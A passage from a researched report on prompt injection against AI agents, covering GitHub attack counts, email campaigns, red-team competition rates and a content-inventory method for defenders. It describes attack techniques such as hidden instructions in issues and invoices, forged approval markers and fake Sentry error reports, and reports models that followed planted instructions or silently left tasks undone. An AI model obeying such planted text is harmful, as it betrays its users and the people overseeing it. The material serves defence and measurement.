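They conclude that such a search mostly finds people talking about prompt injection, though the largest group, 53 matches, was ordinary English that happened to contain one of the phrases. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch one. Searching for phrases on GitHub still turns up discussion of attacks because people report security flaws there, and the search can't distinguish a bug report that quotes an attack from the attack itself. It also misses any attack in different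 words or another language. A project that blocked these phrases would mainly block innocent contributors, including those trying to report an attack.

### Markers that anyone could copy

The friendly uses also create a risk. In one project, agents post a hidden claim on an issue, wait eight seconds, reread the thread and let the earliest claim win. These markers are plain text in a public discussion, so anyone who can comment can forge one. If the agent or script that reads it doesn't check who wrote it, a stranger can give it orders in the project's own format.

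A false claim on an issue would only waste time, but Nakibly and Babo also found 47 markers in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Forging one of these could do more damage. They didn't examine whether the software reading these markers checks who wrote them, so nobody knows how many forgeries would work. They also found no attacker copying a marker that a project really used. The closest case was the fake review note on the Microsoft project, but its author had invented the format.

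### Replaying the attacks on five models

The search found attacks that people had posted, but it could not show whether they worked. To get some idea, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline. They gave each model the role of the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with mock tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools recorded the model's calls without carrying them out.

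Every model received each post twice, once as written and once with the hidden comments removed, for a total of 430 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the model did what the attacker wanted when the hidden text was present and didn't do it when the text was removed. The table gives the results for the 43 original posts.

| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer |
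|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight attacks (19%), seven of them fully and one in part. It followed half of the attacks meant to forge a verdict and about a fifth of those meant to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures occurred when it was acting as an agent that sorts issues. A small, fast model is also the natural choice for that job, because the agent runs on every new issue.

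No model followed any of the attacks in this collection once the hidden comments were removed. However, removing them would also have deleted the markers that projects use to run their own agents.

Opus's 22 silences kept the secrets safe, but they also left the legitimate task undone. An outsider who can't control an agent may still be able to stop it from sorting an issue. (Opus also gave no answer to six of the posts with the hidden text removed, so the visible text was sometimes enough.)

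The scores of zero should be read with some caution. Each model answered each post once, so an attack that needed several steps was judged only on the first step. A model that followed one attack in twenty would have about an 11% chance of following none of the 43. GPT-5.6 Terra also did the first round of judging, including of its own answers. The researchers checked by hand every answer it marked as a successful attack and searched the rest for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels, which should have caught most mistakes. The real projects' instructions and safeguards may also have been stronger or weaker than the short ones in the test.

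### What the count misses

These figures exclude attacks written in plain view and attacks placed in commit messages, code files or instruction files. That leaves out both real cases from earlier sections, since hackerbot-claw replaced a CLAUDE.md file and the weakness at Cline was in how its agent handled issue titles. Comments are thinly covered because they came only from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held roughly 2% of the issues in the researchers' own collection. No person saw any attack that the screening models missed. Because of these gaps, one in 3.3 million is a minimum.

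It is also an average over all of GitHub, which makes it a poor guide to the risk for any one project. Gemini CLI received four of the attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's posts in order, and about 7,300 numbers separate the first attack from the last, so the project received roughly one attack per 2,000 posts. A little-known project with no agent may never receive one.

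Both researchers work at Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, and Nakibly is also at the Technion, an Israeli university. That is a reason to look closely at their method, although a seller would rather find that attacks are common than rare. They published their software and every finding with the reason for its label, so others can check the 43.

### Attacks on ordinary scripts

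Nakibly and Babo left out 30 posts because the attackers had targeted ordinary CI workflows that involved no AI. In these attacks, a workflow pastes an issue's text into a command, and the machine runs any commands the attacker put in it. Maintainers can fix the flaw completely by keeping the text separate from the command, much as parameterised queries do for databases.

The hackerbot-claw campaign tried using a malicious instruction file and exploiting flaws in repositories' workflows. Claude refused to follow the file, but Datadog Security Labs reports that the workflow flaws let the campaign run code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Datadog also found that 38% of organisations had a workflow that was open to script injection or had a dangerous trigger. A security team with limited time should probably look for those flaws first, since attackers already use them and fixes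 last. The same search will also find any workflow that runs an agent.

### The open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang made a comparable count for web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 10 injections per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo put the web's rate at 13 per million, but their figure includes injections that were found through two other search services and weren't among the 1.2 billion addresses.

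The rates look similar, but the people writing the injections have different aims. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl pages, and most seem to have been fighting programs that copy their content. Some tried to spoil the programs' output, some forbade reuse, and others set tests to reveal bots. Across all three sources, only 13 of 15,387 injections were attempts to extract secrets or an agent's standing instructions. On GitHub, stealing secrets was the most common aim of an attack.

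Part of the reason may be that a site owner rarely knows which agents will visit or what they can do, while an attacker on GitHub can find out by reading the workflow file. Motive matters too. Nakibly and Babo cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, hundreds of times the rate in either count. Job applicants have good reason to expect that software will read their résumés, and they know what to ask it for.

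Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%, including six in which the model also pointed it out. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received a page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting but can leave the hidden words behind, with no sign that a human visitor wouldn't see them. Cleaning outside content therefore helps only if it deletes the hidden text.

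### Criminal email written for an AI reader

Evidence about attacks by email comes from messages that security companies happened to notice, because private mail, unlike public repository issues, isn't open for anyone to count.

The clearest case is an invoice fraud that the mail security company Sublime Security saw on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes it second-hand. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and seemed to come from a founder or chief executive of their own company. The attached invoice, supposedly from a cybersecurity firm, was for about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. A fake chain of earlier replies made the request look like part of a longer conversation.

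All of that was for the human reader, but the email also had hidden instructions for any agent that handled it. The agent was to forward the message and its invoice, apparently so that they would reach the company's accounts-payable process. The attacker wanted the invoice paid and wasn't after data. An invoice that arrives from the controller's own mailbox looks as if the controller has seen it, so the person who pays the bills may ask fewer questions.

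Such an attack works only on an agent that can forward mail, not on an assistant that only writes summaries. Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised it and recommended reporting the message. Trent expects the method to spread as criminals see that it works, but he reports no case of an agent forwarding an invoice or a company paying one.

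Barracuda's October report, which Mascellino covers, describes a phishing email with a password-protected attachment. The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by its sender. Hidden content in the email could make an assistant's summary describe it as legitimate or urgent, so that a person who had overlooked the email would go back and open it. The attack needed nothing from the assistant beyond this misleading summary. Barracuda also describes an invoice email whose hidden text was meant to make the summary include an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda doesn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's account describes the effects on assistants only as possibilities.

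KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, gives a similar warning about inboxes in *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?*

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported a case in which an invented email conversation misled an AI summariser without any hidden text. Attacks of this kind are harder to count, because criminals already invent conversations to fool people. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes more than a million messages from early August in which a fake chief executive forwarded a fake exchange with a supplier and asked for nearly $50,000. Smalley's report does not suggest that the senders were targeting AI readers. But an assistant that summarised such an exchange as genuine would help the fraud without receiving any instruction, so a search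 for prompt injection would find nothing.

### Most injected email is aimed at the spam filter

Security companies also use "prompt injection" for emails that target AI mail filters rather than assistants. Many mail filters now use AI to judge whether a message is dangerous, and criminals add hidden text to get the message judged safe. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that these attempts made up almost all of the prompt injections Sublime had been seeing by June 2026.

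Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" only for attacks on filters and calls an attempt to steer an email agent "direct". Most researchers, following Greshake and colleagues, would call both indirect. When the company says indirect prompt injection is growing in email, it means spam written to get past filters, but a reader might reasonably think it means hijacked assistants.

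SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example, a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions for any language model to classify the message as harmless. Other senders hide the text of an innocent newsletter in the email, hoping that it outweighs the suspicious parts. Sublime Security says this could sometimes change the verdict, although its own filter caught the example it published. A researcher told IT Brew about "a few dozen" cases of such hidden filler in one week, but had not seen it work.

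Getting past a filter matters in attacks on agents because an assistant can only read messages that are delivered. But a filter's mistake only lets an email through, while an assistant that acts on the email could forward invoices or search the inbox.

### What Microsoft found when it looked

Microsoft (2026) has come closest to a broad search, because it can scan its security customers' mail. Its researchers looked for a type of invisible character that had become known through work on prompt injection. The first alerts came mostly from the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain such characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining results were harmless, including test messages that security researchers were sending one another.

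On 9 February 2026, the daily number of alerts jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million, and it later reached 2.37 million. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI, although the surge had looked like a wave of attacks on AI. The messages were fake offers of business loans that used invisible characters to break up words that mail filters look for. They kept coming for about three months. Microsoft says that other layers of its protection flagged over 99% of them without relying on the characters.

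As with the phrase search on GitHub, a plausible sign of prompt injection mostly turned up something else, and this became clear only from reading the messages. This is a reason to distrust any figure for injected email that comes straight from a detector. Microsoft's figure of millions is not a count of attacks on assistants, but finding no instructions in a sample doesn't prove that there were none in the rest.

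### No confirmed theft by email

None of these reports shows a criminal's email making an assistant forward a message, leak data or move money. Darktrace, another security company, came closest to claiming real victims when it wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that only a handful of prompt injection victims had been confirmed so far. It was referring to prompt injection in general.

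This is only limited reassurance, because these attacks can go unnoticed. An attack like ShadowLeak leaves nothing in the victim's own records, and an invoice forwarded by an agent looks much like one forwarded by the agent's owner. A company that lost money this way might mistake the loss for ordinary fraud.

No independent count of emails aimed at AI assistants has come to light, so there is no rate for email comparable to the one in 3.3 million. The large mail providers are best placed to produce one, but they would have to publish how many messages they searched and have people read what the detectors flagged, as Nakibly and Babo did.

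## How well current models resist planted instructions

Researchers replayed 43 attacks they had found on GitHub against five recent models, and four of the models followed none of the planted instructions. But these were only the attacks people happened to have posted, and many of the attackers may not have tried very hard. To measure how well a model resists a determined attacker, testers have to attack it themselves, usually many times, and count how often they succeed.

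### What the success rates count

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction in something the agent will read during the task, and checks whether the agent followed the planted instruction. The check, called a judge, can be a program that looks at which tools the agent used, or another language model that reads the agent's reply.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example from email in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the inbox contains a fake marketing email with some text controlled by the attacker. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

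Testers report two success rates for attacks, the share of all attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either rate. The rate per scenario also depends on how many attempts the attackers made, so it means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

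### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, held the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine developers. There were 41 scenarios:

- 18 with agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care and finance
- 15 with coding agents, where the attacker controlled something like a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request
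- 8 with computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard

The published rates for each model leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round, which is why they refer to 37.

Participants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. So 3.2% of attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions. The competition's published rates are per attempt.

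An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In 32 of the scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. The second condition lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in only about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met both in fewer than a quarter of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. For irreversible actions, such as paying a stranger, the relevant rates are those for the action alone, because telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

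Every model failed sometimes. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate per attempt, and they succeeded in all 37 scenarios. The rates for the three Claude models were 0.5% (Opus 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), and the rates for OpenAI's models were also well below most of the others. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents.

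More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a hard test of science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and resistance was weak enough to be chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more, which fits GitInject's finding that the most capable Gemini model it tested still followed malicious instruction files.

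Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best, so readers may wonder whether the test suited them. As a precaution, the organisers showed participants the models under random false names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, and its models did rather badly. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, which is a bigger problem for anyone comparing close scores.

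The attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to a real inbox wouldn't have. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any extra filters, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve with one message.

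That holds only for attackers about as skilled as the participants. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, human attackers beat GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, and GPT-Red beat it in 84%. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so criminals don't have it, but most of the scenarios that withstood the human attacks had a weakness that the human attackers had missed.

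### Whether an attack works on other models

After the competition, the organisers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition and on two others. The success rates ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download. These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

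How well an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who practises on a free, weak model therefore learns little about how to beat the strongest ones, but one who beats the strongest can probably reuse the attack on almost any other model. The 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants sometimes adapted a successful attack for other models, which may make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

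One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four people wrote almost all of the attacks in the four most widely successful groups. If an organisation switches to another vendor after an incident, the same attack may still work unless the new model is clearly more resistant.

Some attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so testing each attack once gives only a rough idea of its success rate.

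### What happens after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 7% | 63% | 99% |

With enough attempts, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once, even if the success rate sounds negligible. At 0.5% per attempt, that takes 139 attempts. These figures apply only to hostile messages, so a thousand ordinary emails handled in a day do not count as a thousand attacks.

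Real attempts are not independent, and this can push the result either way.

For any given average success rate per attempt, the average chance of at least one success over repeated attempts is lower when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. For example, if an agent follows planted instructions half the time on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99, its average success rate per attempt is 0.5%, as in the table. But 200 attempts on a task picked at random would produce a success for only about 1% of tasks, because no number of attempts would work on the other 99.

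This effect appeared in the competition, where Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in 13. Some of the gap may be because attackers put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's February 2026 system card, a report on how a developer tested a new model. According to VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. When attackers made 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed that level by the eighth. With safeguards on, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.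 In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Learning from failures has the opposite effect. If an attacker's first 100 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, and a better approach raises that to 2% for the next 100, the chance of at least one success is 88%. Without the improvement, it would be 18%. An attacker can also look for the weak task. In the earlier example of an agent with one weak task in a hundred, an attacker who knew which task it was would expect to succeed by about the second attempt.

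In the competition, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers as a group were not running out of ideas. Progress against several models sped up at points, probably when somebody found an approach that others could reuse. The formula gives a reasonable picture of why repeated attacks can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. To estimate the risk for a particular agent, a buyer needs the success rate measured after many attempts, on tasks like the ones the agent will do.

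### Why defences do worse against attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to measure how many known attacks it stops, but a real attacker can learn how the defence works and adapt the attack to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that such adapted attacks got past defences that had seemed strong against fixed attacks, including some with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A low attack success rate on a fixed collection shows only that the defence stops those attacks, and its designers may have built it with similar ones in mind.

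*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of attacks from a public email challenge with adaptive attackers. Researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations published it in June 2025.

 

Participants could revise their messages as they went, so the challenge is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do than a list of old attacks. It predates all the models in the table below, so it can't show how well current assistants would resist. The attacks are now public and developers can train models against them, so a model that resists every one might still follow instructions planted in a new email.

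GPT-Red adapted its attacks to manipulate an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy, on which it revised its attacks before using the result on the real agent. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

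### Figures from the vendors' system cards

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train and test its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the instruction is planted in content the model reads, or about 75 times as often. Readers need the indirect rate to judge a vendor's figures for an agent that handles outside content.

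On the same test, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 3.32% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2.94%. Luna did slightly better than the larger GPT-5.6 models, but it was the only model that followed any of the real GitHub attacks in the replay, so small differences on one test are a poor basis for choosing a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the indirect rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement. Some of that improvement is expected when a company trains a model against the same kind of attacker it uses in the test. Gray Swan's attacks are a better check because they come from outside OpenAI. On 1,810 of them, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This improvement is smaller, about threefold, but it suggests that the training also helps against attacks from other sources.

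The attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition was also 8.5%, but that is the rate per attempt. Over 15 independent attempts, it would give about a 74% chance of at least one success. Even after this conversion, the two results aren't comparable, because the attacks also differed.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. These are almost certainly rates per attempt, since a single scenario with a successful attack would be more than 0.41% of the total unless there were more than 240 scenarios. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in its own coding test, but the later attacks were probably stronger, so figures from different system cards don't establish a trend.

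Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, reports that it is the company's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark of 37 scenarios. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and Anthropic's tests included this fallback. Testing this way makes sense for customers, who will get the same combination, but the result doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone. OpenAI also had safeguards on for its Gray Swan test, whereas the competition's organisers wanted them off.

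| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, human attackers | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, human attackers | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | Attempts | 0.41% |
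| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Readers can't use this table to rank developers, because no two of them used the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. It also covers slightly older models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Google's results in the competition paper stop at Gemini 3 Pro and are a weak guide to Gemini 4, because resistance can change so much between generations. The collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

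### How many attempts a real attacker gets

There is good reason for optimism, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each did far better than a predecessor on the same set of attacks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between system cards. OpenAI also says that training against GPT-Red did not make its models less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Otherwise, some of their apparent resistance would have come from doing less.

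An outside attacker may also get very few attempts, because two hundred strange emails to one finance department or two hundred issues on one repository would attract attention. The attacker usually can't see the conversation or how the agent responded, so they learn less from each failure.

But an attacker can spread the attempts over many victims. In an example from Anthropic, the same email goes to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one assistant followed the email's instructions. If the recipients all use the same product, their assistants will tend to react alike, so the email might fail everywhere or work on many of them.

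If the target is a widely sold assistant or a public repository's agent, the attacker can also make the failed attempts on a copy, as GPT-Red did with the simulated vending machine. A company's private, in-house agent is harder to copy, so it is better protected by the small number of attempts an attacker can make.

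## How to list the outside content that agents read

A vendor's tests can show how often a model resists planted instructions, but who can plant them depends on what each organisation lets its agents read. A model that follows one planted instruction in a thousand is at little risk if it reads a mailbox that only staff can write to, but at much more risk if the mailbox's address is on the company's website.

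A content inventory is an organisation's record of which outside content each agent reads, who can write that content, and what the agent can do after reading it. It needs no special software, and a small company can keep it in a spreadsheet.

### Why a list of agents is not enough

Organisations that keep any record usually start by listing their agents. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that they first need a registry of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent that lists its tools, its degree of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs.

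Two agents can have identical cards but very different exposure. Suppose two companies run the same assistant with permission to read one mailbox and send mail from it. One mailbox accepts messages only from colleagues, and the other is the public contact address, so a stranger can reach only the second assistant.

Each row of a content inventory covers one agent and one source. An agent that reads email, a shared drive and the web gets three rows. A mailbox that two agents read gets two rows, because the agents may be able to take different actions after reading the same message.

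Code repositories also need separate rows for different kinds of text. If a company publishes its own software and uses software from others, it needs one row for the issues on its own projects, which strangers can write, and another for the READMEs of the projects it uses, which those projects' maintainers write.

### The fields

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | The agent, and one person who can change its settings or switch it off |
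| Source | One place the agent reads from, such as a mailbox or an issue tracker |
| Who can write to it | The widest group that can put text there, including people without an account |
| How the author is verified | What proves who wrote the text, if anything does |
| Raw or displayed text | Whether the agent gets the underlying text, which can include hidden text, or only what a person would see |
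| What starts a run | A person's request, a schedule, or an event that an outsider can cause |
| Credentials and tools in reach | Everything the agent could use during a run, whether or not the task needs it |
| Exfiltration channels | Every route out, including public comments and images in answers |
| What it keeps in memory | Anything the agent stores in one run and reads in a later one |
| Last review | The date when somebody last compared the row with the real settings |

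The third field is for who can write to a source, but people easily put down who can read it instead. An internal wiki that outsiders can't open may still contain their words if a program copies customers' questions into it every night. When software moves text from one place to another without anyone reading it, everyone who can write to the first place can in effect write to the second. Notes that an agent saves to its memory from strangers' emails are also outside content, even though the agent wrote them.

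Verifying the source of outside content often shows less about who wrote it than people expect. A mail server can check that a message came from the domain in the sender's address, but anyone can register a domain, and criminals also send mail through domains that belong to other people. On GitHub, an account name shows which account posted an issue but very little about the person behind it.

"Raw" is the safe assumption for the next field, since Nakibly and Babo say that most agents on GitHub receive the raw text. Displayed text also varies between sites. A package registry may hide part of a README that GitHub shows, so a colleague who checked the file on one site may not have seen what visitors to the other see.

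The field for credentials and tools should cover both the agent's own permissions and any other jobs that use files the agent can change. Cline's issue-sorting job had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with a job that did.

Some answers will be missing, particularly for products that a vendor runs. It is better to write "unknown" than to guess or leave a gap, and safer to assume the worst case until someone finds the answer.

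### The Sentry case

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page itself sends the report, so its code has to contain a key for sending reports. Anyone who looks at the code can copy the key, but it can't be used to read reports, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish. For years that was a reasonable view, because a fake report could do little more than waste a programmer's time.

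Developers then began connecting their coding agents to Sentry through an MCP server so that the agents could look up errors and fix them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how an outsider can exploit this connection. Tenet's researchers submitted fake error reports containing false repair advice. When a developer asked the agent to deal with the open errors, it followed the advice and ran the researchers' code on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions. The code could access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

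Tenet counted 2,388 organisations that an attacker could have tried, which is not a count of victims, and saw more than 100 agents act on the planted errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with a success rate of 85% in controlled tests, but doesn't specify what the 85% is a share of. The agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

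Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and would not change the underlying design. It only added a filter for one specific piece of text. An attacker can avoid the filter by using other words, which is why David C warns against this kind of blocking.

A security team could easily have overlooked this source. Sentry looks like an internal service because staff have to log in to read the reports, and a list of agents would have shown only a coding assistant connected to an error tracker. Asking who can write the reports would have shown that any visitor to the website can.

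A company that had noticed who could write Sentry's reports could have disconnected Sentry from its agents before anyone sent a fake one. Tenet argues instead that the only place left to catch the attack is the agent itself, when it acts. Nothing before that point does look unauthorised.

### Other sources that people miss

The Next Web describes the same risk in support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation. Contact forms, survey answers, product reviews and calendar invitations also put outsiders' words into systems that look internal. An agent that reads a website's logs will also read what visitors typed into the search box.

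One email can contain several sources. An attachment should have its own row because the agent may extract its text with a separate tool, and that text can differ from what a person sees on the page. Quoted replies should be attributed to whoever sent the message, whatever names appear above them. The invoice fraud that Sublime Security caught in October, for example, included an invented chain of earlier replies.

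If an agent can follow links, nobody can list every page it might read. One row for "any web page", with "anyone" as the author, is accurate enough. An agent limited to particular sites can have a row for each site, but the author is still "anyone" if the site publishes visitors' comments.

Coding agents also read the packages that a project depends on, including their documentation, code comments and error messages. Each package's maintainers can change all of this in the next release. In the demonstration for Mozilla's 0DIN programme, Claude Code followed an instruction in an error message and ran a harmful setup step, so program output belongs in the inventory too.

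### Where to find the answers

An assistant's settings usually list the mailboxes, drives and chat channels connected to it. The person filling in the inventory has to check whether outsiders can add content to each one. For example, a drive may contain a folder shared with suppliers, and a chat channel may have guests.

These settings cover only the agents that somebody already knows about. Google and Microsoft also let administrators see which outside applications have access to company accounts and what each may do there. Administrators can then find assistants that an employee tried and forgot, which may still have permission to read the mailbox, and permissions that are too broad. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

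For agents on GitHub, most of the information needed is in the workflow files. They show which events start a job, what its token permits, which secrets it receives and whether the project has switched off the check for write access. Nakibly and Babo distinguish agents that sort issues, agents that review pull requests, agents that run commands in CI, and coding agents that write changes. A coding agent may run on a developer's computer or in a vendor's cloud, so the repository may have no workflow file for it. The scanning tool Nakibly and Babo released can also show whether hidden text addressed to AI has already arrived.

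A connection to Sentry would appear in the settings for MCP servers and other tool servers. Each server gives an agent new sources as well as new tools, so one line in a settings file can add several rows to the list. Developers often keep these settings on their own computers, where a search of the company's repositories won't find them. Somebody has to collect the files through the software that manages company laptops, or ask developers for them.

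Instruction files are themselves a source and need a row in the list. If a review agent loads them from open pull requests, any outsider can write them. They also contain instructions to read other documents and websites, which then need their own rows.

The last step is to compare the inventory with logs of what the agents fetched. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. A list of every mailbox, repository and site in two weeks of these logs will probably include some that are missing from the inventory. The logs can be very large and repetitive, and tools may do some of their work outside the logging system. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer may not get these logs.

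The inventory should include everything an agent has permission to read. Logs show only the minimum it has read, and an attacker could use a source that the agent hasn't read in the past two weeks.

### A worked example

Brackwater Instruments, an invented company with 80 staff, makes water sensors. It publishes its sensor-reading program as an open-source project on GitHub and runs three agents. Some fields describe an agent as a whole, so it is convenient to record them once per agent.

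| | Invoice assistant | Issue labeller | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Finance manager | Lead maintainer | Head of engineering |
| What starts a run | Every new message | Every new issue | A developer's request |
| Credentials and tools in reach | Reads the invoice mailbox, sends mail from it, prepares payments for a person to approve | Adds labels and comments in one public repository; no shell | Everything the developer can use, including a shell, private code and cloud keys |
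| Exfiltration channels | Email to any address | Public comments | Anything a command can send |
| What it keeps in memory | Notes on suppliers | Nothing | Notes on each project |
| Last review | March 2026 | Never | Never |

To decide which rows matter most, Brackwater gives each of four things between 0 and 3 points.

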